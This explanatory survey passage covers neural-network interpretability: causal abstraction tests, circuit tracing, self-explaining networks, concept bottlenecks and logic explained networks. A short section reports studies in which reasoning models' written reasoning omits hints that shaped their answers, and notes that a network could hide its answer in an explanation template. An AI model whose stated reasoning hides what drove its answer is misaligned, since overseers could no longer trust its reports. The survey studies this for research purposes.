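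Because real networks rarely pass every test, researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of copying tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats this as a measure of how closely an algorithm approximates the network. The measure can also serve as a training target for a proxy. *CAuSE* (2025), a method for explaining classifiers in words, trains its explainer to give the same outputs as the classifier when corresponding internal values change in both. This is more demanding than matching outputs when no internal values are changed, but researchers still have to check the match on interventions not used in training.

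A failed test refutes only the combination of an algorithm and an alignment, so a defender of the algorithm can always look for a better alignment. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) includes a network that answers every case correctly but fails some copying tests under the alignment tried. It also automates the search for alignments and allows a variable to be spread over many neurons.

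### A proxy for one prompt of a language model

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, combine local proxies with interventions. They build a proxy for a language model's computation on a single prompt, the text that the model has to continue.

Besides attention, a transformer contains blocks of ordinary neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues replace these blocks with a transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the blocks' outputs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. People choose a name for each feature by looking at texts that activate it.

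The best transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features. When it replaced the model's neurons, the most likely next word or word fragment matched the original model's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80 per cent confidence.

To get closer to the original, Ameisen and colleagues make a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and then make two changes to the version with the transcoder:

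- They fix the attention patterns at those of the original run, along with the factors the model uses to rescale its internal values.
- They add error terms, which equal the difference between what the original neurons produced and what the transcoder produced.

The local replacement model's outputs now match the original's exactly. This match is no evidence for the transcoder's features, because the error terms would make up the difference even if the transcoder were useless. Ameisen and colleagues say the match doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. They compare the local replacement model to an approximation of a function around one point, which agrees with the function nearby and diverges further away. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for the largest one on Claude 3.5 Haiku,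 a commercial model of the time.

The resulting explanation is a graph of active features, with arrows showing how strongly each one contributes to others and to the output. The graph also includes the error terms, but no arrows lead into them, so whatever they absorb remains unexplained. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moves between words but not why. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Removing the least influential parts typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, but loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.

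The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and interventions can refute it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku computing 36 + 59, the graph shows one pathway that computes the last digit and others that compute the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The approximate size stayed the same, but the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. If suppressing one digit's features makes the model double the other digit, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The results support the separate pathways but not this rule for the last digit, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into it.

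They also tested the graphs more systematically. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers, more in size than in direction. These experiments kept the attention patterns fixed, so they could not show whether a change would have made the model attend to different words.

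Cross-layer features can also make the graph too simple. On a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. This graph is easier to read, but it hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the original model works through such a chain, the shorter graph is unfaithful.

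Anthropic's researchers say that the graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that their published examples are successes. Another reason for caution is that Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders scored high on interpretability, and transcoders are closely related to autoencoders. Features that are easy to name may therefore not be the ones the model uses, so most of the evidence has to come from the interventions.

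### When any algorithm can pass

An alignment must specify what counts as a variable's value inside the network. The simplest choice is the values of a group of neurons. A more flexible approach transforms all the values in a layer into new coordinates and assigns some of these to the variable. To intervene, we transform the layer's values, replace the assigned coordinates with those from another run, and transform the result back. If the transformation is linear, each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the neurons' values. An unrestricted transformation can be any reversible function.

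Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the unrestricted version makes the test worthless. Under five assumptions, every algorithm is a causal abstraction of every network, as long as we count only interventions with values that come from actual inputs:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different values in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
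3. In every layer, some set of values would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task, so its ordinary outputs are the same as the algorithm's.

The fifth assumption limits the theorem to algorithms that give the right answers, but these are the competing algorithms that cannot be told apart by their outputs. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable, although the second and third can fail in some networks.

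The proof depends on how much freedom the transformation has. Under the second assumption, the values in a layer identify the input completely. After a copy, the coordinates usually form a combination that no ordinary input produces, so the transformation can turn them back into any values we choose. Under the third assumption, some values lead to the output that the algorithm requires, and the transformation can select them. If the adding network meets the assumptions, one transformation makes "x + y first" pass every test and another does the same for "y + z first". Our table separated these hypotheses only because we kept the meaning of "the copied value" fixed.

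Sutter and colleagues also found such transformations in practice. Language models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks the name based on the order in which the names occur. With a complex enough transformation, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on untrained language models with random weights. The algorithm could also be aligned with trained models that were too small to do the task. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Much of the computation attributed to the network must have come from the transformation.

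A suitable transformation isn't always easy to find. In another task, a network received two pairs of numerical inputs and had to judge whether the two inputs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. One of the three algorithms tested stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy even with non-linear transformations. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the transformations they tried were too small for it.

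### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Several explanations can still fit a network after complicated transformations are banned. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different computations produce the same XOR outputs, such as "at least one, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

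Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations of its units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' values, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for ways to align each one with groups of neurons so that it passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 such alignments, with at least one for each algorithm.

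When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. None of the networks had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity.

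These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm at two places in the network as two incompatible explanations. A user who only wants to know which algorithm the network uses might not care where it is. The networks are also tiny, and XOR has only four basic inputs, so few experiments could distinguish between the explanations. But part of a larger network, trained to recognise handwritten zeros and ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but say that somebody would have to demonstrate it.

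They also consider whether it matters that different explanations can pass the same tests. If we only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that helps us do that may be good enough. But it won't satisfy someone who was told it was "the network's reason" and then learns that a different one passed too. Preferring the simplest explanation is also arbitrary when an entirely different one is only slightly longer.

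### Restrictions that make failure possible

A claim about computation is refutable only if the network could fail the test. The most direct way to make failure possible is to restrict the alignment before testing, for instance to groups of neurons or to linear transformations. In the experiment with names, linear transformations came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear transformations where there is reason to think that the network encodes the relevant features linearly. But they cannot justify this assumption in general, and there is growing evidence that networks encode some features nonlinearly. After a failure, a defender can therefore say that the algorithm is right and the assumption about encoding is wrong. This reply is legitimate if it leads to a new test, but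 it becomes an ad hoc rescue if the defender keeps allowing more complex transformations until one passes.

Another remedy is to test the alignment on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues learned the transformation on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. The transformation had learned to handle particular names, but an account of the network's general method should not depend on them. Friedman and colleagues' results suggest that the new inputs should also differ in structure.

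The comparison with random copies of a network, which cast doubt on the probes on BERT, is a useful test here too. The unrestricted transformations in the experiment with names fail this test.

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria to reduce the number of rival explanations that remain. An explanation would have to account for all of the network's internal states, and experiments would have to justify anything it left out. They also favour testing an explanation in several independent ways. These measures do not guarantee that only one explanation will remain.

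All these tests require access to the network's internal values. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a software library for finding feature circuits and intervening on them, makes such experiments easier for outsiders who have this access, and its developers have tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights. Journalists can refute a claim about the outputs of a proprietary tool like COMPAS, but only the company, or someone it gives access to, can test a claim about the tool's computation.

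## Networks that compute their predictions from their explanations

A self-explaining network is one that computes its prediction from the same quantities it presents as its explanation. Its designers choose these quantities in advance to try to avoid having to search for an explanation after training. Experiments on a trained network can rule out some accounts of how it works, but they often leave several possible.

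Some researchers use the term more loosely. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, includes any network with a built-in module that generates explanations. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, includes any system that outputs both a decision and an explanation of it, but he also shows that the explanation may be unrelated to the decision. Two research groups built networks that examine nodules in lung scans and output a diagnosis along with scores for visual attributes such as texture. Both groups said that the attributes explain the diagnosis because the branches that output them share their early layers. Elton objects that neither group presented evidence that the scores have anything to do with the diagnosis. In the layout he describes, the texture score doesn't feed into the diagnosis, so a clinician who corrected a wrong score would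 not change the diagnosis.

On its own, the condition is easy to meet. The small train network computes its output as 1.1h₁ − 0.9h₂. It would count as self-explaining if it displayed h₁, h₂ and their weights, even though neither hidden unit stands for anything a person can name.

### From a linear model to a self-explaining network

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start with a linear model and make it more flexible step by step:

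1. The linear model is f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ, leaving out the constant. People can follow it because the inputs are things somebody observed, each coefficient θᵢ shows how strongly its input counts for or against the answer, and the contributions simply add up.
2. The coefficients may now depend on the case, so f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ. A deep network computes them afresh each time. A short closed car might then count for a lot on one train and for little on another.
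3. A small number of concepts replace the raw inputs, so f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x). The raw inputs of an image are pixels, and people rarely reason about single pixels. A concept might instead be a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit. Another network computes the concept values hᵢ(x) from the image.
4. Another function may replace the sum, as long as it keeps the contributions separate and never decreases when one of them grows. The networks in the experiments all use the sum.

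The explanation of an answer is the list of concept values and their coefficients. If there are several possible answers, each has its own coefficients, and the explanation gives those for the predicted answer.

Step 2 makes the model far less readable than it looks. If the model has a single input x that is never zero, we can write any function F as θ(x)·x by choosing θ(x) = F(x)/x. The formula still looks linear, but the coefficient contains the entire black box. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that, without further constraints, such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network, so they add a penalty during training to keep the coefficients steady around each case.

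### What the penalty guarantees

If the coefficients were fixed numbers, a small change to the image could affect the output only through the concepts. The output's gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each raw input, would then equal the coefficients times the gradients of the concepts. The penalty measures how far the network departs from this:

penalty(x) = ‖∇f(x) − Σ θᵢ(x)∇hᵢ(x)‖

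By the product rule,

∇f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)∇hᵢ(x) + Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)

so the penalty is the size of the second sum, which is the part of the output's response that comes from changes in the coefficients. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the penalty, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on steadiness.

If the penalty is zero at x, the coefficients correctly describe how a very small change to the image affects the output, which changes by θᵢ for each unit of change in hᵢ. This guarantee is substantial because it accounts for how the network computes its coefficients.

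A zero penalty does not guarantee that the coefficients stay the same, because changes in them can cancel out. Suppose the two concepts are the raw inputs and f = √(h₁² + h₂²), with coefficients θ₁ = h₁/f and θ₂ = h₂/f. The penalty is zero everywhere except at (0, 0), where the coefficients are undefined. At (3, 4) the coefficients are 0.6 and 0.8, and the output is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. At (4, 3) the coefficients are 0.8 and 0.6. The same swap occurs between (0.03, 0.04) and (0.04, 0.03), which are nearly identical inputs.

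Training applies the penalty only at the training cases and weighs it against accuracy, so the penalty rarely reaches zero. It also does not restrict how quickly the concept values change with the image.

### A train with two concepts

Suppose a self-explaining network reads drawings of trains. Its two concepts are meant to stand for a short closed car and a triangular load, and each value, from 0 to 1, shows how strongly the network detects the feature. For one drawing, it presents this explanation:

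| Concept | Value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short closed car | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Triangular load | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

The total is 1.5, which is above zero, so the network answers "eastbound".

The statement that the first concept added 1.8 to the total is true by construction, so no train could refute it. But most readers will draw further conclusions from the table, and counterexamples could refute these:

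- *A slightly fainter short closed car would lower the total in proportion.* Suppose somebody blurs the drawing a little and the first concept falls from 0.9 to 0.8. At a coefficient of 2.0, the total should fall by 0.2, to 1.3. But if the coefficient also falls, to 1.25, the total is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.3 = 0.7. The blurred drawing refutes the conclusion, although its own explanation adds up perfectly. The penalty should make such cases rarer.
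- *Without the short closed car, the answer would be "westbound".* If we set the first contribution to zero by hand, −0.3 remains, but this is only arithmetic. If we redraw the car as open and run the network again, both coefficients may change and the answer may still be "eastbound".
- *The first concept detects short closed cars.* A drawing with a high value and no such car would refute this.
- *Trains with a short closed car are eastbound.* A westbound train with such a car would refute this claim about the world.

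So the design guarantees only one claim about the network's computation, about its last step. It doesn't show how the network arrived at 0.9 and 2.0.

### The demands and the experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want explanations to be explicit (immediately understandable), faithful (the scores show what really matters to the prediction) and stable (similar cases get similar explanations). They also make three demands on the concepts:

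- Fidelity, which here means that the concepts preserve the relevant information about the input. A further network tries to reconstruct the input from the concept values, and its error counts against the model in training.
- Diversity, which means that a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to describe an input. Training encourages this by favouring descriptions in which few concepts are active.
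- Grounding, which means that a person can tell what each concept stands for. Training does nothing to ensure this. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show the training examples with the highest values for each concept, and people have to work out what these have in common.

They test faithfulness by setting a coefficient to zero and checking whether the predicted class becomes less probable. They consider this more reliable than blanking out pixels in an ordinary network. But removing a term from a sum lowers the total by exactly that term, so a good result mostly confirms that the network adds up its contributions as designed.

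The networks were accurate. On handwritten digits, they classified 99.11 per cent of test images correctly without the penalty and 98.7 per cent with the largest λ tried. On the COMPAS data about defendants, using the raw features as concepts, they reached 82.02 per cent, against 78.54 per cent for logistic regression, a standard linear method. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, they reached 78.56 per cent, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe as on par for networks of that size. The CIFAR10 network mistook a deer in one photograph for a ship, and its explanation suggested that it had relied on the blue background, which anyone looking at the photograph can reject as a reason to call the animal a ship.

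The explanations were also consistently more stable than those from LIME, SHAP and several heat-map methods. However, the stability measure for the self-explaining network divides the change in its coefficients by the change in its concepts, while for the other methods it divides by the change in the raw input. A network that learns its own concepts can therefore score well even when a tiny change to the image completely alters the concept values, as long as the coefficients stay the same.

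### Changing the concepts without changing the answer

In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited this weakness. They started with an image of a 9 and searched for small pixel changes that would bring its concept values close to those of a 2 while the network still classified it as a 9. The search succeeded, and the coefficients hardly changed. Across the test set, the distance in concept values between an altered image and an image of a different digit was typically smaller than the distance between an unaltered image and the nearest image of the same digit.

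Zheng and colleagues had expected the coefficients to change as if the network had been given a 2, and they do not explain why this did not happen. A real 2 and the altered 9 have similar concept values, but the network gives different answers, so the coefficients must account for much of the difference. A reader who looks only at which concepts are present will miss part of the reason for the network's answer.

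They also attacked an older design that compares an image with 15 learned prototypes, or typical digits. Its coefficients are the same for every image, so it scores a perfect zero on the stability measure. Yet the network still labelled an altered 2 as "2" when the closest prototype was a 0, which to a user amounts to the explanation "it is a 2 because it looks like a 0".

These attacks refute the claim that similar images get similar explanations, and they cast doubt on the meaning of the concepts. The claim that the network computed its answer from the displayed quantities remains true. Zheng and colleagues suggest training the concepts on such altered images, or requiring the concepts themselves to stay steady.

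### A companion network

Another approach leaves the predictor alone and trains a second network beside it to explain it. FLINT, which Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, presented in 2021, works like this:

1. The predictor is an ordinary deep network.
2. The companion reads one or two of the predictor's later hidden layers and computes 24 to 36 concept values from them.
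3. The companion predicts a class from a weighted sum of these values.
4. Training rewards the companion for matching the predictor's answers, for preserving information about the image, and for using few concepts on each image but many across the whole collection.

The companion meets the condition for its own predictions. The predictor does not, because it never uses the companion's concepts, so for the predictor the companion is a proxy with inside access. Parekh and colleagues compared both with an ordinary network and with the 2018 design. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the companion's fidelity:

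| Images | Ordinary network | 2018 design | FLINT's predictor | FLINT's companion | Companion agrees with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 98.9 | 98.4 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 90.4 | 84.2 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 84.7 | 77.8 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 93.2 |
| Sketches (QuickDraw) | 85.3 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 90.8 |

LIME's fidelity on the same images ranged from 95.6 per cent on digits to 31.5 per cent on photographs, although the comparison is uneven because LIME has no access to the hidden layers. On photographs, the predictor and the companion are almost equally accurate but give different answers for about 7 images in 100. In those cases, the companion's explanation supports its own answer, not the predictor's. Parekh and colleagues recommend treating such a conflict as a possible warning about the prediction.

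They also concede that they cannot guarantee complete faithfulness, because the two networks differ in their last part. To fix this, they discard the predictor's last part and use the companion to make the decisions, which puts Rudin's argument against proxies into practice. Accuracy falls by less than one percentage point on three of the four collections and by 3.7 points on clothing. The resulting self-explaining network is more accurate than the 2018 design on clothing and photographs. Its concepts still have to mean something, and in a survey about the sketches, 20 people agreed with correct descriptions of the concepts 77.5 per cent of the time.

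### Reasons written in words

A network's explanation can also be written in sentences. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, studied a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The model generates an explanation, and a separate network then predicts the label from this explanation alone, so the model meets the condition exactly.

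To look for contradictions, Camburu and colleagues took an explanation from the model and turned it into an opposing one, for instance by deleting "not". A network trained to generate second sentences from explanations then proposed a new one that might lead the model to produce the opposing explanation. They ran the original model on this sentence and counted a contradiction only if its explanation exactly matched the opposing one.

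One of the cases described a man snowboarding in midair. The model classified the statement that he is outside in the snow as following from this description, with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside". But it classified the statement that he is outside as a contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside". From 9,824 test cases, the search produced 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. In a sample of 100 pairs, 82 per cent used realistic sentences, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.5 per cent of the test cases. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand had found none.

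At least one of the two sentences about snowboarding makes a false claim about the world, but Camburu and colleagues point out that a contradiction does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. A model might detect a dog in a picture when asked one question and overlook it when asked another. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" would then both correctly report what the model had detected.

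The experiment also reveals a loophole in the condition. The human-written explanations that the model learned from mostly follow templates that depend on the label, such as "X implies Y" when one sentence follows from the other, or "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for a contradiction. The second network may be able to infer the label from the template alone. If so, the first network could compute the answer in some unknown way and encode it in the template it uses. The prediction would still depend entirely on the explanation, but not on the reason the explanation gives.

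Today's reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, do not even meet the condition. The answer can depend on the written text, but the model can also still use the question directly. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises several recent attempts to measure how much the text matters:

- In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models revealed that they had used a hint in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. A hint here is a clue to the answer that researchers add to the question. If the clue determined the answer and the text leaves it out, the stated reason is incomplete.
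- A 2026 study corrupted individual steps of the reasoning and measured the effect on the answer. The effect vanished 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the text, so the answer no longer depended on the steps after that point.
- Young (2026) tested 12 models whose weights are public and measured faithfulness between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent. The way a model was trained predicted its score better than its size did.
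- Another 2026 study found that training which rewards only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy stayed the same.

These percentages are not comparable because they come from different tests. The hint test checks for one particular omission, while corrupting a step shows whether the answer depends on that step. Either test can refute the claim that a text gives the model's reasons, but a text that passes either one may still be incomplete.

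### Explanatory alignment

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, propose a stricter version of the condition, which they call explanatory alignment. An explanation in their sense is a set of scores for features, and it is aligned if it meets three requirements:

1. The scores are part of the model, and nobody has to estimate them afterwards.
2. The scores lead directly to the prediction through a simple operation, such as a weighted sum.
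3. The features are fully interpretable.

The 2018 design often fails the third requirement. Lobet and Chiaromonte point out that ordinary networks already combine learned features linearly in their last layer. Replacing those fixed weights with coefficients from another network adds a second black box.

Their pointwise-interpretable networks, or PiNets, therefore keep the varying coefficients and drop the learned concepts. The prediction is

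ŷ = a + Σ πᵢ(x)zᵢ

where the user chooses the features zᵢ, and the network learns only the constant a and the coefficients πᵢ(x). In the experiments on artificial images, the features are pixels. An encoder extracts information from the image, a decoder turns it into one coefficient per pixel, and the network multiplies these by the pixels and adds up the results.

Alignment does not prevent meaningless explanations. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to decide whether images of simple shapes contain a triangle. With a crude decoder, the network was highly accurate, but the pixels it highlighted matched the triangles hardly better than chance. It had apparently computed the answer early and passed it through the decoder as an arbitrary pattern of coefficients, much as a template can carry a label. With a decoder that preserves the layout of the image, the highlighted areas matched the triangles.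 Providing the correct areas for 25 training images (3 per cent) during training improved the match substantially.

Lobet and Chiaromonte also use a test that an aligned explanation can fail. They multiply the image by its coefficients, which dims everything the explanation marks as unimportant, and run the network again. If the explanation contains enough information for the prediction, the answer should stay the same. Accuracy fell sharply with the crude decoder and fell least with an average of several PiNets.

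Even a sensible-looking map may mislead, because each coefficient can depend on the whole image. A network might highlight a cat only because it has detected a litter box elsewhere. The cat's pixels would then add up to the answer "cat", but the evidence would come from the litter box. Lobet and Chiaromonte treat independence from such context as a separate requirement that alignment does not guarantee.

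A second experiment used satellite images of floods. A PiNet learned only from the total flooded and dry areas in each image, and it had to predict these totals by adding up a map it produced. People can check this map pixel by pixel against the ground, so the explanation is also a refutable claim about the world. For water, the PiNet's overlap with hand-drawn maps was 0.256, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.332 for a network trained on the hand-drawn maps. For dry land, the two networks scored about the same, at 0.819 and 0.814.

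Flooding suits this design because "this pixel is under water" is a reason in itself. Single pixels are poor reasons for identifying a tumour or a handwritten 7, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola replaced them with learned concepts. These concepts might explain much more than pixels do, but users can't be as sure what they mean. One possible solution is for people to name the concepts in advance and train the network to recognise them.

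## Networks built from named concepts and logical clauses

A radiologist who grades arthritis in a knee already has a list of things to look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a network to fill in such a list and then to grade the knee from the list alone. The network has two parts:

- The concept part, g, computes one value for each named concept from the image x.
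- The answer part, f, computes the answer from those values, so the output is f(g(x)).

To build a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and during training penalise any difference between a unit's value and the label a person gave for its concept. People have to label the concepts in the training images, but not in new ones.

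In the 2018 self-explaining design, the image also determined the coefficients, so nobody could say how the answer would change if a concept's value changed. In Koh and colleagues' design, the image can affect the answer only through the concept values. If the radiologist rejects the network's finding of a bone spur and sets its value to zero, the network gives the same answer as it would for any image that produced the resulting values. Koh and colleagues also trained networks with the same layout as the lung-scan networks that Elton criticised. These were the most accurate on birds, but they don't allow such corrections.

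### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training:

- *Independent*: the answer part learns from people's concept labels, and the concept part separately learns to predict those labels.
- *Sequential*: the concept part learns first, and the answer part then learns from its predictions, errors included.
- *Joint*: both parts learn together, by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the total error in the concepts.

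With λ at zero, joint training produces an ordinary network. As λ grows, it approaches sequential training.

One task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 knee X-rays and ten concepts that radiologists had scored. The other was to identify which of 200 species appeared in each of 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. In the table, the knee figures are root mean square errors, which give large mistakes extra weight, and the bird figures are percentages of wrong predictions.

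| Training | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5 | 9.3 |

Using named concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, and sequential training needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match the ordinary network. On the bird images, using concepts lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The ordinary network has no concept units, so its concept errors were measured with probes, and they were clearly larger than those of the networks trained on concepts. Probes on a 2018-style self-explaining network did no better on the knee X-rays, with an error of 0.676. If we already know which concepts specialists use, training the network on them works better than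 trying to find them in it afterwards.

Named concepts can also make a network less dependent on accidental clues, such as the background of a photo. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one kind of place in training and a different kind in the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test birds, while the networks with concepts misclassified between 48.2 and 49.6 per cent. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds and the network is less likely to associate it with one of them. But Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to help.

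### Correcting a concept by hand

To measure how much corrections help, Koh and colleagues simulated a specialist who always knows the true value of a concept. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, independent training did slightly worse than the other methods, but after all ten it did best. Its answer part had learned from people's labels, which are what corrections supply, while the other answer parts had learned from predicted values, which are distributed differently.

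Corrections also helped on birds, but it took several to make a large difference. Koh and colleagues asked about attributes in random order, so many questions were probably irrelevant to the bird in the picture. Corrections were also harder to make with sequential and joint training, because the concept units output scores with no fixed maximum and it isn't obvious which score means "true". Koh and colleagues used a score near the top of the range seen in training. Squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 made corrections work better, but raised the share of misidentified birds from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

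Correcting a concept can even make the answer worse when the correction is right. In a joint network for knees with λ at only 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts, such as bone spurs, with the true ones slightly increased the error in the grade. Training had put so much weight on the grade that the units no longer matched their labels well, and the answer part had learned to use them as they were. Accuracy figures don't reliably reveal such problems. When Koh and colleagues replaced the answer part for knees, a small three-layer network, with a single linear layer, accuracy before correction hardly changed but corrections helped less, which they could not explain.

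The simulated specialist also had two advantages over a real one: it never made a mistake, and on birds its answers came close to revealing the species. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up the bird labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow was, even one that looked different. They call the bird results optimistic for this reason, and say that showing the benefit for radiologists would take careful studies with people.

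A user can refute two kinds of claim here. She can check the claim "This knee has a bone spur" on the X-ray. She can also test "Without the bone spur, the grade would be lower" at once by changing the network's value for bone spurs, but the result describes the network's output, not the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the network's value for swelling could then improve its predicted grade, but reducing the swelling itself would not improve the knee.

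Her correction changes the answer for one X-ray but not the network's weights, so the network can falsely detect a bone spur again in the next image with the same flaw. She also can't see how the answer part combines the ten concepts, because it has three layers of weights.

### Reading a rule off the answer part

Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, propose networks whose inputs are named concepts and whose behaviour a logical rule can summarise. Such a network can serve as the answer part of a concept bottleneck, work directly on data with meaningful inputs, or act as a proxy for another network. In one of their examples, the rule "wolf if and only if snow and tree" suggests that the training photographs of wolves were biased.

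To keep the rules short, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, in *Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, make the concepts compete. For each possible answer, the method works like this:

1. For each concept j, add up the absolute sizes of the weights that leave it. Call the total γⱼ.
2. Turn the totals into shares, αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(γₗ/τ), where the sum runs over all the concepts. A smaller τ makes the shares more unequal.
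3. Divide each share by the largest one, and multiply the concept's value by the result. The most important concept keeps its full value and the others fade.
4. During training, penalise the entropy −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ, which is lowest when a single concept has the whole share.
5. After training, drop every concept whose scaled share is below 0.5, and round the remaining values to true or false. List the combinations that occur in the data, with the network's answer for each.
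6. Turn each combination with the answer "yes" into a conjunction, such as "short closed car and not triangular load". Join the conjunctions with "or", starting with those that cover the most cases, for as long as this improves accuracy on separate data, and simplify the result.

Suppose the weights leaving "short closed car" add up to 3.0, those leaving "triangular load" to 1.0 and those leaving "three-wheeled car" to 0.5, with τ at 1. The shares are 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07, and the scaled shares are 1, 0.14 and 0.08. Only "short closed car" survives, so no other concept can appear in the rule. In general, a concept survives if its total is within about 0.69τ of the largest.

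The dropped concepts still influence the network. In the example, the network receives the triangular load at 14 per cent of its value, which could change the answer for a train near the borderline. Rounding also hides differences, because concept values of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "true". The weights determine which concepts the rule may mention, but the rule is fitted to the network's answers. The rule is therefore a claim about outputs, and Barbiero and colleagues measure its fidelity as they would for any proxy. In the table, "consistency" measures how far the rules from five training runs on different parts of the data use the same concepts. All figures are percentages.

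| Task | Entropy-based network | Ordinary network | Decision tree | Fidelity of rules | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival after intensive care | 79.05 | 77.81 | 77.53 | 79.11 | 28.75 |
| Electoral democracy or not | 94.51 | 94.53 | 85.61 | 90.90 | 46.25 |
| Odd or even digit | 99.81 | 99.72 | 99.75 | 99.63 | 100.00 |
| Bird species | 92.95 | 93.10 | 81.62 | 99.86 | 35.52 |

The networks are about as accurate as ordinary ones. Barbiero and colleagues measure a rule's length by the number of terms in a standard form, and take about nine terms as the most a lay reader can handle. They report that their rules are much shorter than those from decision trees and Bayesian rule lists, two other readable methods, and almost as accurate.

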